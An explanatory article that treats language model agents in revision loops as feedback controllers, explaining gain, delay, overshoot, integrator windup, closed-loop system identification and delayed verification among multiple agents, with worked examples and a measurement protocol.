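# Language model agents as feedback controllers: measuring overshoot, oscillation and integrator windup

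## Feedback loops and where a language model sits in them

In a feedback loop, the result of one action helps determine the next. Control engineers design such loops, usually for heating systems, aircraft and chemical plants, and explain why some settle while others oscillate or run away. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly applied ideas from control engineering to large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it one fragment at a time. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys both the use of language models to design or run controllers and the use of control theory to steer the models.

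The two fields meet most directly in the language model agent, a model run repeatedly, with each output changing its next input. An agent that reads a test result, compares it with a goal and edits its work again forms a feedback loop in the engineer's sense. The engineer's measurements may not work on such an agent, though, if its behaviour is too irregular to model.

### The parts of a loop

When a room's thermostat is set to 21 °C, that temperature is the setpoint, the value the loop is meant to reach and hold. If the room is at 18 °C, the error is 3 degrees, the difference between the setpoint and the room's temperature. The thermostat is the controller, the part that turns the error into an action, and the heated room is the plant, the thing under control. Gain is the size of the corrective action per unit of error. A controller that opens a valve by 10% for each missing degree has twice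 the gain of one that opens it by 5%. Delay is the time between an event and the first action that takes account of it, or between an action and its effect. A radiator full of hot water keeps warming the room after the boiler stops, so the temperature can pass the setpoint even when the thermostat switches off on time.

The simplest thermostats only switch on and off, at two slightly different temperatures. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, simulated one with the two temperatures 1 K (one degree) apart. The room temperature swung by about 1.7 K, because the heat reaching the room took a few minutes to change after each switch. A narrower gap reduces the swing but causes more switching and wear. A steady swing can therefore be an accepted part of a design rather than a sign of a fault.

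A draft that must be 1,000 words long can take the place of the room. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built this loop in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. A program counts the words and reports the exact gap, a language model rewrites the text, and the cycle repeats until the draft passes or the model has used eight revisions. The required length is the setpoint, and the number of missing or surplus words is the error. The draft is the plant, the model is the controller, and the gain is the number of words the model adds or removes per word of reported gap. The checker reports after every revision, so the delay is as short as possible. The delay would be longer for an agent whose tests run only after every third edit.

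### Controller, plant or both

The same language model can be either the controller in a feedback loop or the plant, the system being controlled. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), the model acts as a thermostat. It receives the current temperature, the surrounding temperature and the setpoint, and returns commands for a heater and a fan. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) treat the model as the plant, whose output should acquire some property, such as a given level of formality. The controller is a person or a second AI agent, and its actions are prompts. It can observe only the model's output, not the model's internal state.

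An agent can be a controller and a plant at the same time. A coding agent that edits a file until the tests pass is the file's controller, but it is also the plant for a programmer who keeps correcting its approach through prompts. Engineers also place models one level above an ordinary controller. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) leaves the conventional loop running and has the model propose changes to it after a fault. A validation step accepts or rejects each proposal, and after a fixed number of rejections an engineered safety fallback takes over.

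The harness is the software between the model and its task. It builds the model's input, runs its actions and decides when to stop. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the harness the controller and treat the model as an open-loop component, which receives no information about results except what the harness puts in its input. They infer that stability is a property of the harness and not of the model. That inference goes too far, because the gain depends at least partly on the model. When Jiang's group gave different models the same draft and the same exact feedback, the models edited it differently.

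The harness determines which error reaches the model, how late it arrives, how much history comes with it and when the loop ends. Any of these can change the response, and with it an agent's benchmark score. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) reaches a similar position mathematically. It describes the plant and the agent's memory, tool outputs and computing delay in one set of equations, because combinations of these parts impose stability conditions that do not appear when each part is analysed alone. A measured instability therefore belongs to the combination of model, sampling settings, harness, checker and task, not to the model alone.

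### The simplest loop

Suppose that every edit changes the draft by k times the current error. The error left over is then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t) = (1 − k) e(t),

and after t edits it is (1 − k)^t times the error at the start. Everything depends on the factor 1 − k. For a draft that begins 100 words short, and ignoring fractions of a word, the first four edits go as follows.

| Gain k | Factor 1 − k | Error at the start and after each edit | Behaviour |
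|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 | steady decay |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5, 6.25 | damped alternation |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 100, −150, 225, −337.5, 506.25 | growing alternation |

When k is between 0 and 1, the draft approaches its target length from one side. When k is 1, a single edit reaches the target. Between 1 and 2, each edit overshoots, but by less than the one before. At 2, the draft alternates indefinitely between 100 words short and 100 words over, and above 2 the swings grow. The limit of 2 assumes that each edit responds to the latest error; delay lowers it.

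The error shrinks at the same rate in the first two rows, so they can be distinguished only if the log records the error's sign as well as its size.

If k is negative, the correction goes the wrong way and the error grows without changing sign. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports something similar in small models that call software tools. Leaving a failed call and its error message in the transcript made all six models more likely to issue the identical call again. The study's "corrective gain" averaged −17.38 nats, a logarithmic unit of probability. Its sign can be compared to that of a negative k, but its value can't be used in the equation above because it measures a change in log-probability, not an action per unit of error.

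Jiang and colleagues define the signed error d(t) as the word count minus the target and the edit a(t) as the change in word count, so d(t+1) = d(t) + a(t) is true by definition for any edit. The simple loop also assumes that a(t) = −k d(t), meaning that one number, k, describes the response to every error. This is an empirical claim, and some of the models they tested violate it. One cut too much when the draft was too long and added too little when it was too short.

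### Measuring the response

Engineers usually characterise a loop by changing the setpoint suddenly and recording the result, called the step response. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Step response specifications* defines percent overshoot as the peak value minus the final value, divided by the final value. That formula suits a response that starts from zero. A draft that starts at 900 words, peaks at 1,050 and ends at 1,000 overshoots by 5% of its final length but by 50% of the change it had to make, and only the second figure allows comparison between large and small corrections. The final value may also differ from the setpoint, so a response can exceed its final value without reaching the target. For an agent with a goal, it is more useful to measure overshoot as the distance past the setpoint.

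Settling time is how long the output takes to enter a band around its final value and stay there. University of Illinois' *Time Domain Performance* uses a band of 5% and notes that 1% and 2% are also used. With a band of 5% of the initial error, the loops with k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 both settle after five edits. Steady-state error is the setpoint minus the final value. A loop that never comes to rest has neither a settling time nor a steady-state error. If it keeps oscillating, an observer can measure the amplitude and period once the initial transient has passed. If it diverges, the error grows from step to step until something outside the equation, such as a length limit, stops it.

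Agents complicate these measurements. Many harnesses stop at the first success, as the draft loop does, so they record when the agent first reached the setpoint but not whether it would have stayed there. A fixed budget can make a converging loop look like a failure, because with k = 0.1, 43% of the error remains after eight edits. Language model output is also partly random, so two identical, undisturbed runs can differ. Evaluators need to know how often this happens, a rate called the stochastic floor, before they can count a few reversals in one run as oscillation.

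### Proportional, integral and derivative action

An edit of k times the error is proportional action, the first of three terms in the most common industrial controller. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, write that controller as

u = k_p e + k_i ∫ e dt + k_d de/dt,

where u is the action and the three constants are gains. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the sum of past errors, and the derivative term on where the error is heading. The initials give the name PID. The textbook cites a survey of more than eleven thousand regulatory controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, of which 97% used this scheme.

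Proportional action alone can leave a lasting error, which the draft example does not show. A heated room constantly loses heat. If the error were zero, a purely proportional controller would supply no heat, and the room would cool. The temperature therefore settles below the setpoint, where the error is just large enough for the heater to replace the lost heat. In Åström and Murray's example, a requested change of 1 leaves a steady-state error of 0.5 at a gain of 1, 0.33 at a gain of 2 and 0.17 at a gain of 5. Raising the gain further would reduce the error, but the loop oscillates more and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

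The simple loop reached its target exactly because a draft keeps its length when nobody edits it. If a formatting step strips 20 words after every edit, the offset returns. The error then follows e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t) + 20 and settles at 20/k, which leaves the draft 40 words short when k is 0.5.

Integral action removes the offset. While any error remains, the running sum of the error keeps changing the action, so the loop can be at rest only when the error is zero. This holds for nonlinear plants too, but only if the loop comes to rest, and too much integral gain can make it oscillate instead. Derivative action reduces the correction when the error is already shrinking fast, but it also amplifies measurement noise.

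Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, found the same pattern inside a language model. They treated the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer, as the plant and the layers as time steps. Proportional steering left a lasting offset, adding the integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. Because the researchers wrote that controller themselves, their result is no evidence that an agent revising text computes anything like a running sum of its errors.

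### Integrator windup

Integrator windup occurs when the action reaches a limit and the running sum keeps growing. Once the controller commands more than a fully open valve can deliver, the valve stays where it is and small changes in the error no longer move it, so the loop is open. The error persists, so the integral term keeps growing with no further effect on the plant. When the value eventually reaches the setpoint, the error is zero, but the stored sum is so large that the controller still commands full action. The sum can shrink only while the error has the opposite sign, so the value has to go past the setpoint and stay there until the excess is gone.

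Åström and Murray illustrate integrator windup with a simulated car on cruise control that reaches a hill too steep for the engine. The slope begins at 5 seconds, and the throttle soon reaches its limit. By 25 seconds the car is back at the set speed, but the throttle is still fully open, and the car goes well above the set speed before settling at about 40 seconds.

Integrator windup can also occur when a building's heating shuts down overnight. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heating plant that is off from 22:00 to 06:00 while its proportional-integral controller, with a setpoint of 21 °C, stays active. For those eight hours, the controller adds up an error it cannot correct. After the restart, the accumulated sum holds the valve fully open, and the room overshoots by more than 6 K and does not recover within the simulated period. With protection against windup, the overshoot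 stays below 0.5 K.

The protection they simulated first is back-calculation, which Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, describe as the most widely implemented method in industry. At each sampling step the controller compares the action it requested with the action the plant received, and corrects its stored sum:

new sum = old sum + K_i T_s × error + (T_s / T_t) × (applied action − requested action).

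K_i is the integral gain, T_s is the time between samples, and T_t is a constant that sets the speed of the correction. When the action is within its limits, the last bracket is zero and the controller behaves normally. At the upper limit, the bracket is negative and reduces the sum. This keeps the request close to what the plant can deliver, so the action can respond almost at once when the error changes sign. A common rule of thumb is to set T_t equal to the controller's integral time, which is its proportional gain divided by its integral gain. A much smaller value resets the sum too quickly and harms performance.

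Another method, conditional integration, stops the summing while the action is at its limit. In the heating case, an even simpler remedy is to switch the controller off together with the plant, which worked as well as back-calculation in the simulation. None of these methods increases the heater's power, so the slower response caused by the physical limit remains, as University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* notes.

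Windup requires both an accumulated error and a limit on the action. Other things being equal, recovery from windup is slower the longer the action was blocked, which is not true of excessive gain. An agent's transcript of failed attempts may resemble an accumulated error, but the resemblance alone does not show that it works as one.

### What a diagnosis needs

An agent that adds a paragraph, deletes it and adds it again can be described as oscillating, but this behavior has several possible causes. The gain may be too high, meaning that the agent corrects too strongly for each error. Two checks may conflict, so that satisfying one violates the other. The reversals may also be chance. Each cause calls for a different repair, so describing the behavior as oscillation isn't enough to choose one.

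The first requirement is to measure the signed error at every step and record the action taken and any limit that constrained it. The second is a model that predicts runs not used to fit it. Jiang and colleagues estimated each language model's typical edit for each requested correction on 24 texts and checked the resulting curves on 48 others. They then used the curves to predict edits in separate multi-round revisions, where the prediction errors fell.

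The third is an intervention whose result can be predicted from the model. If an agent alternates because k is 1.5, a harness that reports only half of each gap should reduce the effective gain to 0.75. An error of 100 words should shrink to 25 and then to about 6, without changing sign. Continued alternation would count against the explanation. If the cause is windup, clearing the accumulated history while keeping the current error and the limit unchanged should speed up recovery, most of all after a long blockage.

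The forecast also has to be about a specific outcome. When models were stuck repeating old drafts, Jiang's team removed the earlier dialogue but kept the current draft and feedback. This changed how often the models stopped repeating themselves, but it did not reliably raise the share of drafts that passed in the end.

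## How to identify an unknown controller from its inputs and outputs

A language model has no gain setting that an engineer can look up, so any simple rule its behaviour follows in a loop has to be inferred from records of what it read and what it did next. System identification is the branch of control engineering that estimates a mathematical model of a system from measured inputs and outputs. Engineers choose an input and an output, vary the input on purpose, fit a mathematical model, and check it on runs not used in the fit. The system they identify is usually a plant, but here it is the controller, so the input is the value or error the agent reads and the output is the action it takes.

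Language models can also carry out system identification on other systems, which is a different task from identifying the language model itself as a controller. In *ASIA*, Piga and Forgione (2026) gave a coding agent plain-English descriptions of a pair of water tanks and a small drone and let it search for models that predicted their behavior. For the tanks, it tried 15 configurations, and its final model was about as accurate as the best published ones. The study did not measure the agent's own gain or delay.

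### From a test signal to a fitted model

In the draft-length loop, the natural input is the reported gap in words and the output is the change in word count, both of which the harness can log after every revision. If the harness also reports missing keywords, that report should be included as an input, because adding a keyword adds words. If the report is left out, those extra words distort the estimated gain.

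An experimenter can learn almost nothing about how an agent handles errors while it stays at its target, so the experimenter must introduce some. This deliberate, known variation is called the excitation. A step is a sustained change, such as raising the target from 1,000 to 1,100 words, and it shows overshoot and any lasting offset. An impulse lasts one round, such as the insertion of 50 surplus words, and the following rounds show the delay and how long the response lasts. A pseudo-random signal adds or removes, say, 20 words per round in an order that looks random but comes from a recorded sequence. Each change is small, and the mix of slow and fast changes tests many kinds of response in one run.

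The usual first model is ARX, short for autoregressive with exogenous input, which predicts a system's output from its own recent outputs and from recent inputs. Let y(t) be the draft's distance from its target, positive when the draft is too long, and u(t) the agent's edit. An ARX model of the agent is then

u(t) = a_1 u(t−1) + … + a_n u(t−n) + b_0 y(t) + b_1 y(t−1) + … + b_m y(t−m) + ε(t),

where ε(t) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared ε(t). If each row of a matrix Φ holds the values that multiply the coefficients at one step, and the vector U holds the edits, the solution is (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀU. With b_0 alone, this reduces to the sum of y × u divided by the sum of y². Suppose an agent receives three separate drafts that are 100 words short, 50 short and 20 over, and edits them by +60, +20 and −10. The estimate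 is −7,200/12,900, a gain of about 0.56.

If b_0 is near zero and b_1 is not, the agent responds one step late. An agent that summed its past errors, as an integral controller does, would follow u(t) = u(t−1) − k_i y(t), so a_1 would be close to 1. But a positive a_1 is only weak evidence that the agent sums its errors, because random deviations that persist from one step to the next also make a_1 positive.

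Extra coefficients always improve the fit to old data, so the check needs fresh runs. Predicting one step ahead is an easy test because the model receives the true past at each step. A harder test is to start the model from one state and have it continue from its own predictions. For the drone, Piga and Forgione's agent fitted models to flights with swept-frequency, pseudo-random and step-like commands and scored them on 50-step forecasts. The researchers kept a flight of a different shape for the final test.

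### Frequency response, coherence and margins

Engineers often describe the same behaviour by frequency. When the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, usually with a different amplitude and a shift in time. For each frequency, the frequency response gives the ratio of output amplitude to input amplitude and the shift, expressed as an angle called the phase. Engineers estimate it from records by dividing the cross-spectrum of input and output by the power spectrum of the input. The cross-spectrum measures how the input and output vary together at each frequency.

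Coherence is the share, from 0 to 1, of the output's power at a given frequency that a linear relation to the input explains. Randomness, nonlinear behaviour, changes in the controller over time and unrecorded inputs all lower it.

The frequency response also shows how close a loop is to instability. Suppose an agent always corrects half of the current error in a draft that otherwise keeps its length. One trip round the loop multiplies a variation with angular frequency ω per revision by 0.5/(2 sin(ω/2)) and delays its phase by 90° + ω/2. Slow variations come back larger, fast ones come back smaller, and those at the crossover frequency, here a cycle of about 12.4 revisions, come back the same size. The lag at crossover is 104.5°, which leaves a phase margin of 75.5° before the 180° that would sustain an oscillation indefinitely. Each added revision of delay increases the lag there by 29°,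 so the loop stays stable with two of them but not three. The gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable, is 4, because the limit without delay is a gain of 2.

### Why the logs of a working agent mislead

It is tempting to skip the test signals and regress logged actions on logged errors. In a feedback loop, the answer can be wrong however long the log is. Suppose the plant is

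y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t) + v(t)

and the agent is

u(t) = −0.5 y(t) + w(t),

where v is an outside disturbance and w is the agent's own deviation from its rule. The true gain is 0.5. Let w have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 from one step to the next, as it might if a model rereads its earlier output and repeats a misjudgement. In a long log, the regression of u on y has the slope

−0.5 + C/V,

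where C is the covariance of w(t) with y(t) and V is the variance of y. The regression is correct only if C is zero. But the previous w helped to put the draft where it is now, and the present w resembles the previous one.

Putting the agent's rule into the plant equation gives y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + w(t) + v(t). When v = 0, half of w(t−1) carries over into w(t) on average, so C = 0.5 × (0.5C + 1), which gives C = 2/3. The variance satisfies V = 0.25V + 1 + C, so V = 20/9. C/V is therefore 0.3 and the slope is −0.2. An observer would report a gain of 0.2, less than half the true value.

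Now let v have a variance of 9 and be independent of w and of its own past. C remains 2/3, but V = 0.25V + 1 + C + 9, so V = 128/9. C/V falls to about 0.047 and the estimated gain rises to about 0.45. The disturbance v improves the estimate because it moves the draft independently of the agent's own deviations. If w did not persist, C would be zero and the simple regression would be correct even without v.

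Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture course at Linköping University, gives two reasons why closed-loop data are difficult. The input correlates with past noise, which biases several standard methods, and the data may contain too little information to determine a unique model. The example has both problems. An ARX model can represent the persistent noise, because the agent's rule is equivalent to

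u(t) = 0.5 u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t) + 0.25 y(t−1) + ε(t),

with an unpredictable ε. When v is present, least squares recovers these coefficients from a long log. When v = 0, y(t) always equals y(t−1) + u(t−1), so the third regressor adds nothing to the other two and the coefficients have no unique solution. The log then fits equally well with an agent that ignores the current error and removes a quarter of the previous one.

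High coherence between y and u does not show that the estimated frequency response is the controller's. With v = 0, every action equals the next change in y, so the coherence is 1, but the frequency response calculated from y and u is the inverse of the plant's. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, warn of the same error in measurements on pilots, where the estimate approaches minus the inverse of the aircraft's response when the test signal is weak. *Closed-Loop Systems Model Estimation Methods*, from NI's engineering software documentation, describes how to detect feedback in a record of unknown origin by estimating the impulse response at negative lags, which are times before the input. Significant values at those lags imply a feedback loop.

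Weak excitation also increases the data needed. *Effect of the Number of Samples on Parameter Bias* (Durand Solis, 2025) reports simulations of three controlled processes with a constant setpoint. Accurate and nearly unbiased ARX estimates required at least 2,000 samples, and standard confidence intervals often understated the uncertainty when there were fewer. A draft loop limited to eight revisions supplies at most eight actions per run, and pooling runs helps only if the agent follows the same rule in all of them.

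A related problem in language model training is called exposure bias. A model learns to continue human text but then has to continue its own. Amo Alonso and Pavone equate this with fitting a model to data collected without feedback and then using it in a feedback loop. The model can be arbitrarily inaccurate in the loop even if its prediction error was small during fitting. To their knowledge, nobody has yet applied the full theory of closed-loop identification to text generation. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) uses the theory to interpret problems in training models on one another's outputs, but explicitly as an analogy.

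### Direct, indirect and joint identification

Engineers have three approaches to closed-loop data. One is direct identification, which fits the agent's actions to its inputs as if there were no feedback. The ARX fit above is an example. According to Enqvist, direct identification requires informative data and a model flexible enough to describe both the system and its noise.

The other two approaches rely on a recorded test signal that is independent of the agent's noise. In the example, the harness could generate v by adding or deleting a known, random number of words after each edit. Indirect identification measures the response of the whole loop, then uses the known part to calculate the unknown part. A disturbance of 10 words leaves an average error of 5 words after the next edit, so the loop multiplies the error by 0.5 per edit. Because the plant only adds up edits, the agent's gain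 must be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Textbooks usually assume a known controller and an unknown plant. The reverse suits software because the plant can be known exactly, as in a harness that counts words.

Joint input-output identification treats the agent's input and output as two responses to the test signal and divides one by the other:

estimated gain = −cov(u(t), v(t−1)) / cov(y(t), v(t−1)).

With the figures above, this is 4.5/9 = 0.5. The persistence of w no longer matters, because w is unrelated to v. The standard error is about sd(w) / (sd(v) × √n), where sd is the standard deviation and n is the number of steps. With 100 steps, it is about 0.03 when v has nine times the variance of w, and 0.1 when the variances are equal. NI describes a two-stage version for plants. For an agent, the first stage would estimate the part of the agent's input that comes from the test signal, and the second would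 fit the actions to that part alone.

| Approach | Information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the agent's inputs and actions | bias if the noise model is wrong |
| Indirect | test signal, plant value, exact plant model | errors in the plant model enter the estimate |
| Joint | test signal, the agent's inputs and actions | usually less precise than a correct direct fit |

An unrecorded limit on draft length would be one such error in the plant model. Direct and indirect identification require the same conditions for a unique answer, but they can give different results, as Pelckmans (2010) points out in lecture slides. A large disagreement is a reason to re-examine the assumptions. Adding a test signal also works for nonlinear systems, but the loop has to stay stable during the test. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization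 Guarantees* (2026) requires this stability for data collection because the measurements could otherwise grow without bound.

### Freezing the state

With a software agent, the experimenter can save everything the model is about to read, change only the reported error, and rerun the model from the same point as often as needed. This is hardly possible with a pilot or a boiler. It opens the loop because the experimenter chooses the error. The error therefore cannot correlate with the agent's noise, and ordinary regression has no feedback bias. Repeating the same input also lets the experimenter separate the agent's average action from its random spread.

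Jiang and colleagues used this method to measure how models respond to exact length feedback. They kept each draft fixed and changed the target and the checker's message together, so the message stayed accurate. Each request was to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words, which gave 286 edits per model for fitting and 571 for checking. A model's response curve shows its median edit for each request and can reveal a dead zone, a range of errors to which the model doesn't respond.

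They ran each combination of text and request once, with random sampling switched off, so the spread in their data comes from differences between texts. To measure an agent's randomness, an experimenter needs many replies with sampling on. If edits at a fixed request have a standard deviation of 20 words, 25 replies at each of the 12 requests (300 in all) would give the gain of a straight-line fit with a standard error of about 0.05. More than four-fifths of that precision comes from the two requests of 50 words. The average edit at any single request would still have a standard error of 4 words, which is too large to tell whether the agent responds to a gap of 2 words. Reducing that error to 1 word would take 400 replies per request.

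A response measured in a frozen state may not carry over to the running loop, where the agent also reads its earlier attempts. Jiang's group checked this on 20,069 edits from separate multi-round revisions by nine models. Each model's own curve predicted its edits with an average error of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a curve shared by all models. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, however, the shared curve had an error of 6.3 words and the model's own curve 9.8. For six of the nine models, predicting no change in length gave a smaller error than the model's own curve. The curves therefore capture some differences between models, but for most of these models they do not yet predict the next edit well.

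### The human operator as precedent

Long before language models, engineers studied another noisy, adaptable controller, the human operator. McRuer and Krendel recount that early British investigators considered a mathematical study of piloted flight almost impossible because a pilot would change methods to suit each aircraft. During the Second World War, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin nevertheless measured how people aimed a power-driven gun, hoping to find an approximately linear law. He divided their behaviour into a describing function, which is the linear response that best matches the operator for a given kind of input, and a remnant, which is everything else. This division is always possible, but it is useful when the linear part predicts new cases and the remnant is small or at least regular.

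The best-known result is the crossover model, one of the approximately linear pilot models that McRuer and Jex (1967), in *A Review of Quasi-Linear Pilot Models*, surveyed. In the experiments behind it, an operator saw only an error on a screen and moved a stick to cancel it while a random-looking signal kept changing the target. When the stick controlled the speed of the output, a trained pilot's action was roughly proportional to the error, with a delay of 0.14 seconds. When it controlled acceleration, the same pilot responded to the error's rate of change and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. When it set position directly, another, less trained operator acted on the accumulated error. The people changed their response, but near the crossover frequency operator and machine together kept the same form:

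Y_p Y_c = ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω).

Y_p and Y_c are the frequency responses of the pilot and the controlled machine, ω_c is the crossover frequency, τ is the delay and j is the square root of −1. Together, the pilot and the machine behave like an integrator with a delay, and the loop becomes unstable when ω_c τ reaches π/2.

The crossover model predicts the adaptation that had made pilots hard to identify. If the machine becomes twice as sensitive, the pilot should halve the gain and leave the crossover frequency ω_c unchanged, and McRuer and Krendel report that pilots do this. For slow inputs, the model also predicts a mean squared error of about one third of (ω_i/ω_c)² times the mean square of the input, where ω_i is the highest frequency in the input. When the input becomes too fast, a higher gain increases the error, and pilots do lower their gain.

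Measurements from many laboratories agreed with the crossover model for trained operators who gave one displayed error their full attention. The model described the size of the response better than its phase and was inaccurate far from the crossover frequency. MathWorks' *Pilot Models*, a set of simulation components, still includes it and Tustin's model, but MathWorks warns that the crossover model is not valid for sudden inputs such as a step. The model also does not cover driving round a curve, and *Measuring and Modeling Driver Steering Behavior* (2017) describes a project to extend it to that task.

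The remnant grew roughly in proportion to the variance of the error and was larger when operators had to respond to the error's rate of change. McRuer and Krendel attribute most of it to random variation in the operator's gain or delay, although some was present even without any input. They also found thresholds below which operators ignored an error, the equivalent of a dead zone.

The method later spread beyond vehicles, for example to John Sterman's fitted rule for how people order stock. For language model agents, the precedent shows that a random and adaptable controller can have a useful linear description within a well-defined task, but that a gain measured with one plant may be wrong for another. An experimenter could test whether a language model compensates as a pilot does by having the harness apply only half of every edit and checking whether the agent's edits double in size.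 An agent that reads its whole transcript also has much more to respond to than a pilot who sees a single error on a screen.

### A protocol for an agent

The numbers below are starting points for a loop like the draft-length task. Values from a pilot run should replace them once the spread of the agent's actions is known.

1. Fix the model version, sampling settings, harness, checker and set of tasks. Log the signed error the agent reads, the action it requests, the action the harness applies and any limit in between.
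2. Run 50 pairs of identical, undisturbed runs to estimate the stochastic floor. Let runs continue after the first success.
3. Save 20 states from different tasks, some early and some late in a run, with their full history. At each one, vary only the requested correction over 12 values and sample 25 replies per value, 6,000 in all. Include a report of zero error as a control, and repeat part of the set with the history removed and with the same error in different words. Treat the task as the unit when calculating uncertainty, because many replies from one text reveal little about other texts.
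4. Excite the running loop in 100 runs of eight revisions by adding or deleting real words in a recorded random order. A model that recounts the draft could notice a false report, and one that sees the whole transcript could anticipate a regular pattern. McRuer and Krendel wanted random-looking signals for pilots for that second reason. If the disturbance is as variable as the agent's own noise, 800 steps give a standard error of about 0.035 for a constant gain. Use each sequence twice on the same task, so that differences between the two runs expose the agent's randomness. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, analyse direct, indirect and joint methods for such pairs of experiments with identical excitation.
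5. Fit a constant gain first, then an ARX model and a response curve, and test for linearity before reporting margins. Compare the gain from the frozen states with the joint estimate from the running loop. If they differ by more than their uncertainty, the agent's history or a changing rule may be affecting its actions.
6. Freeze the fitted models and forecast whole runs on new tasks, with a disturbance of a different shape. Compare the forecasts with two simple alternatives, no action and one response curve shared by all models. Then change the loop in a way that played no part in the fit, for instance by reporting only half of each gap, and check whether overshoot and settling time change by the amount the model predicts.

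## What mathematical models of these loops prove

An experimenter who has estimated an agent's gain and delay can calculate whether the loop will settle, overshoot or diverge. This prediction holds for any loop that obeys the assumed equation, but it is not evidence that a language model obeys that equation. Researchers have proved much more about such equations than they have measured about whether language models obey them.

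### How delay lowers the stable gain

When every edit to a draft responds to the current error, the loop is stable up to a gain of 2. Suppose instead that the agent reads a report that is d edits old, perhaps because the checker is slow. The error then follows

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−d).

At the limit of stability, the error keeps swinging with a constant amplitude. Treat it as a sine wave that advances by an angle θ per edit. The change from one edit to the next, e(t+1) − e(t), is then a sine wave too, 2 sin(θ/2) times as large as the error and 90° + θ/2 ahead of it. The equation requires this change to equal −k e(t−d), which is k times as large as the error and 180° − dθ ahead of it. Matching the angles gives θ = 180°/(2d+1), and matching the sizes gives

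k = 2 sin(θ/2) = 2 sin(π/(4d+2)),

with the last angle in radians. Larger values of θ also match, but only at higher gains. The loop is stable at every positive gain below this limit and unstable at every gain above it. At the limit, one full swing takes 4d + 2 edits.

Overshoot begins at a much lower gain. The error can approach zero from one side only if it can shrink to a constant positive fraction r of its previous value with each edit, which requires k = r^d (1 − r). The right-hand side is largest at r = d/(d+1), and its value there is the highest gain at which the loop can avoid overshoot.

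| Delay d, in edits | Highest gain without overshoot | Stability limit | Edits per swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.347 | 18 |

If a draft has been 100 words short for two rounds and the agent edits it with a delay of one edit and a gain of 0.5, the error goes 100, 50, 0, −25, −25, −12.5, 0, 6.25. When the draft reaches its target, the agent is still reading the previous report, which showed 50 missing words, so it adds 25 more. The overshoot is 25% of the starting error. Without the delay, the same agent would not overshoot. The same arithmetic applies to a stock of goods when deliveries arrive some time after the order.

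An undelayed agent with a gain of 1.25 also overshoots by 25%, but its error changes sign after every edit, whereas the delayed agent's draft stays too long for three rounds. A log of signed errors can therefore distinguish the two cases. This matters because sending the latest report fixes only the delayed loop.

### Delayed verification among several agents

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, extends the delayed loop to a group of agents that discuss a claim while a verifier corrects them. Each agent holds one number, such as an estimate of a quantity, and its error is the difference from the true value. Some agents, the correctors, always hold the true value. The errors of the others follow

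e(t+1) = (I − ηL) e(t) − ηκ e(t−δ) + ηg.

Here e(t) is the list of errors and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The first term describes the debate, in which each agent moves towards its neighbours at rate η. The matrix L has each agent's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 in the entries for each pair of listed agents that talk to each other. The second term describes verification, which pulls every agent towards the truth with strength κ but responds to errors δ rounds old. The last term is a constant push g from faulty agents that never give up a wrong belief.

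Because influence is mutual, L is symmetric, and the group's errors split into separate patterns, or modes, that do not affect one another. Each mode has its own number μ, an eigenvalue of L, and follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) − β x(t−δ) + constant, where a = 1 − ημ and β = ηκ.

A network of any size thus reduces to several copies of a one-line delayed loop. For a between 0 and 1, the loop is stable exactly when β is below

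β_c = sin θ / sin(δθ),

where θ is the smallest positive angle for which a = sin((δ+1)θ) / sin(δθ). As a approaches 1, β_c approaches the earlier limit, 2 sin(π/(4δ+2)). With a delay of two rounds it simplifies to (√(a² + 4) − a)/2. For delays of two rounds or more, the limit falls as a rises, so the slowest mode becomes unstable first.

In one example, two agents talk to each other and to one corrector each, with η = 0.2 and a delay of two rounds. When both err by the same amount in the same direction, talking to each other doesn't reduce the error, so μ is 1 and a is 0.8. When they err in opposite directions, they also pull each other back, so μ is 3 and a is 0.4. The limit on β is 0.677 in the first case and 0.820 in the second, so the shared error becomes unstable first, once κ exceeds about 3.4. If only one agent can hear a corrector, the limit on κ falls to 3.2.

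If faulty agents push both members of the pair equally, their errors settle at g/(1 + κ) rather than zero. Stronger verification reduces this lasting error but brings the group closer to oscillation, as higher gain does when heating a room.

The limit is far lower when the agents' messages to each other are also delayed. If those messages and the verifier share the delay δ, the system is stable only if η(μ + κ) is below 2 sin(π/(4δ+2)) for every mode. In the example, debate alone contributes 0.6 and the bound is 0.618, so κ has to stay below 0.09.

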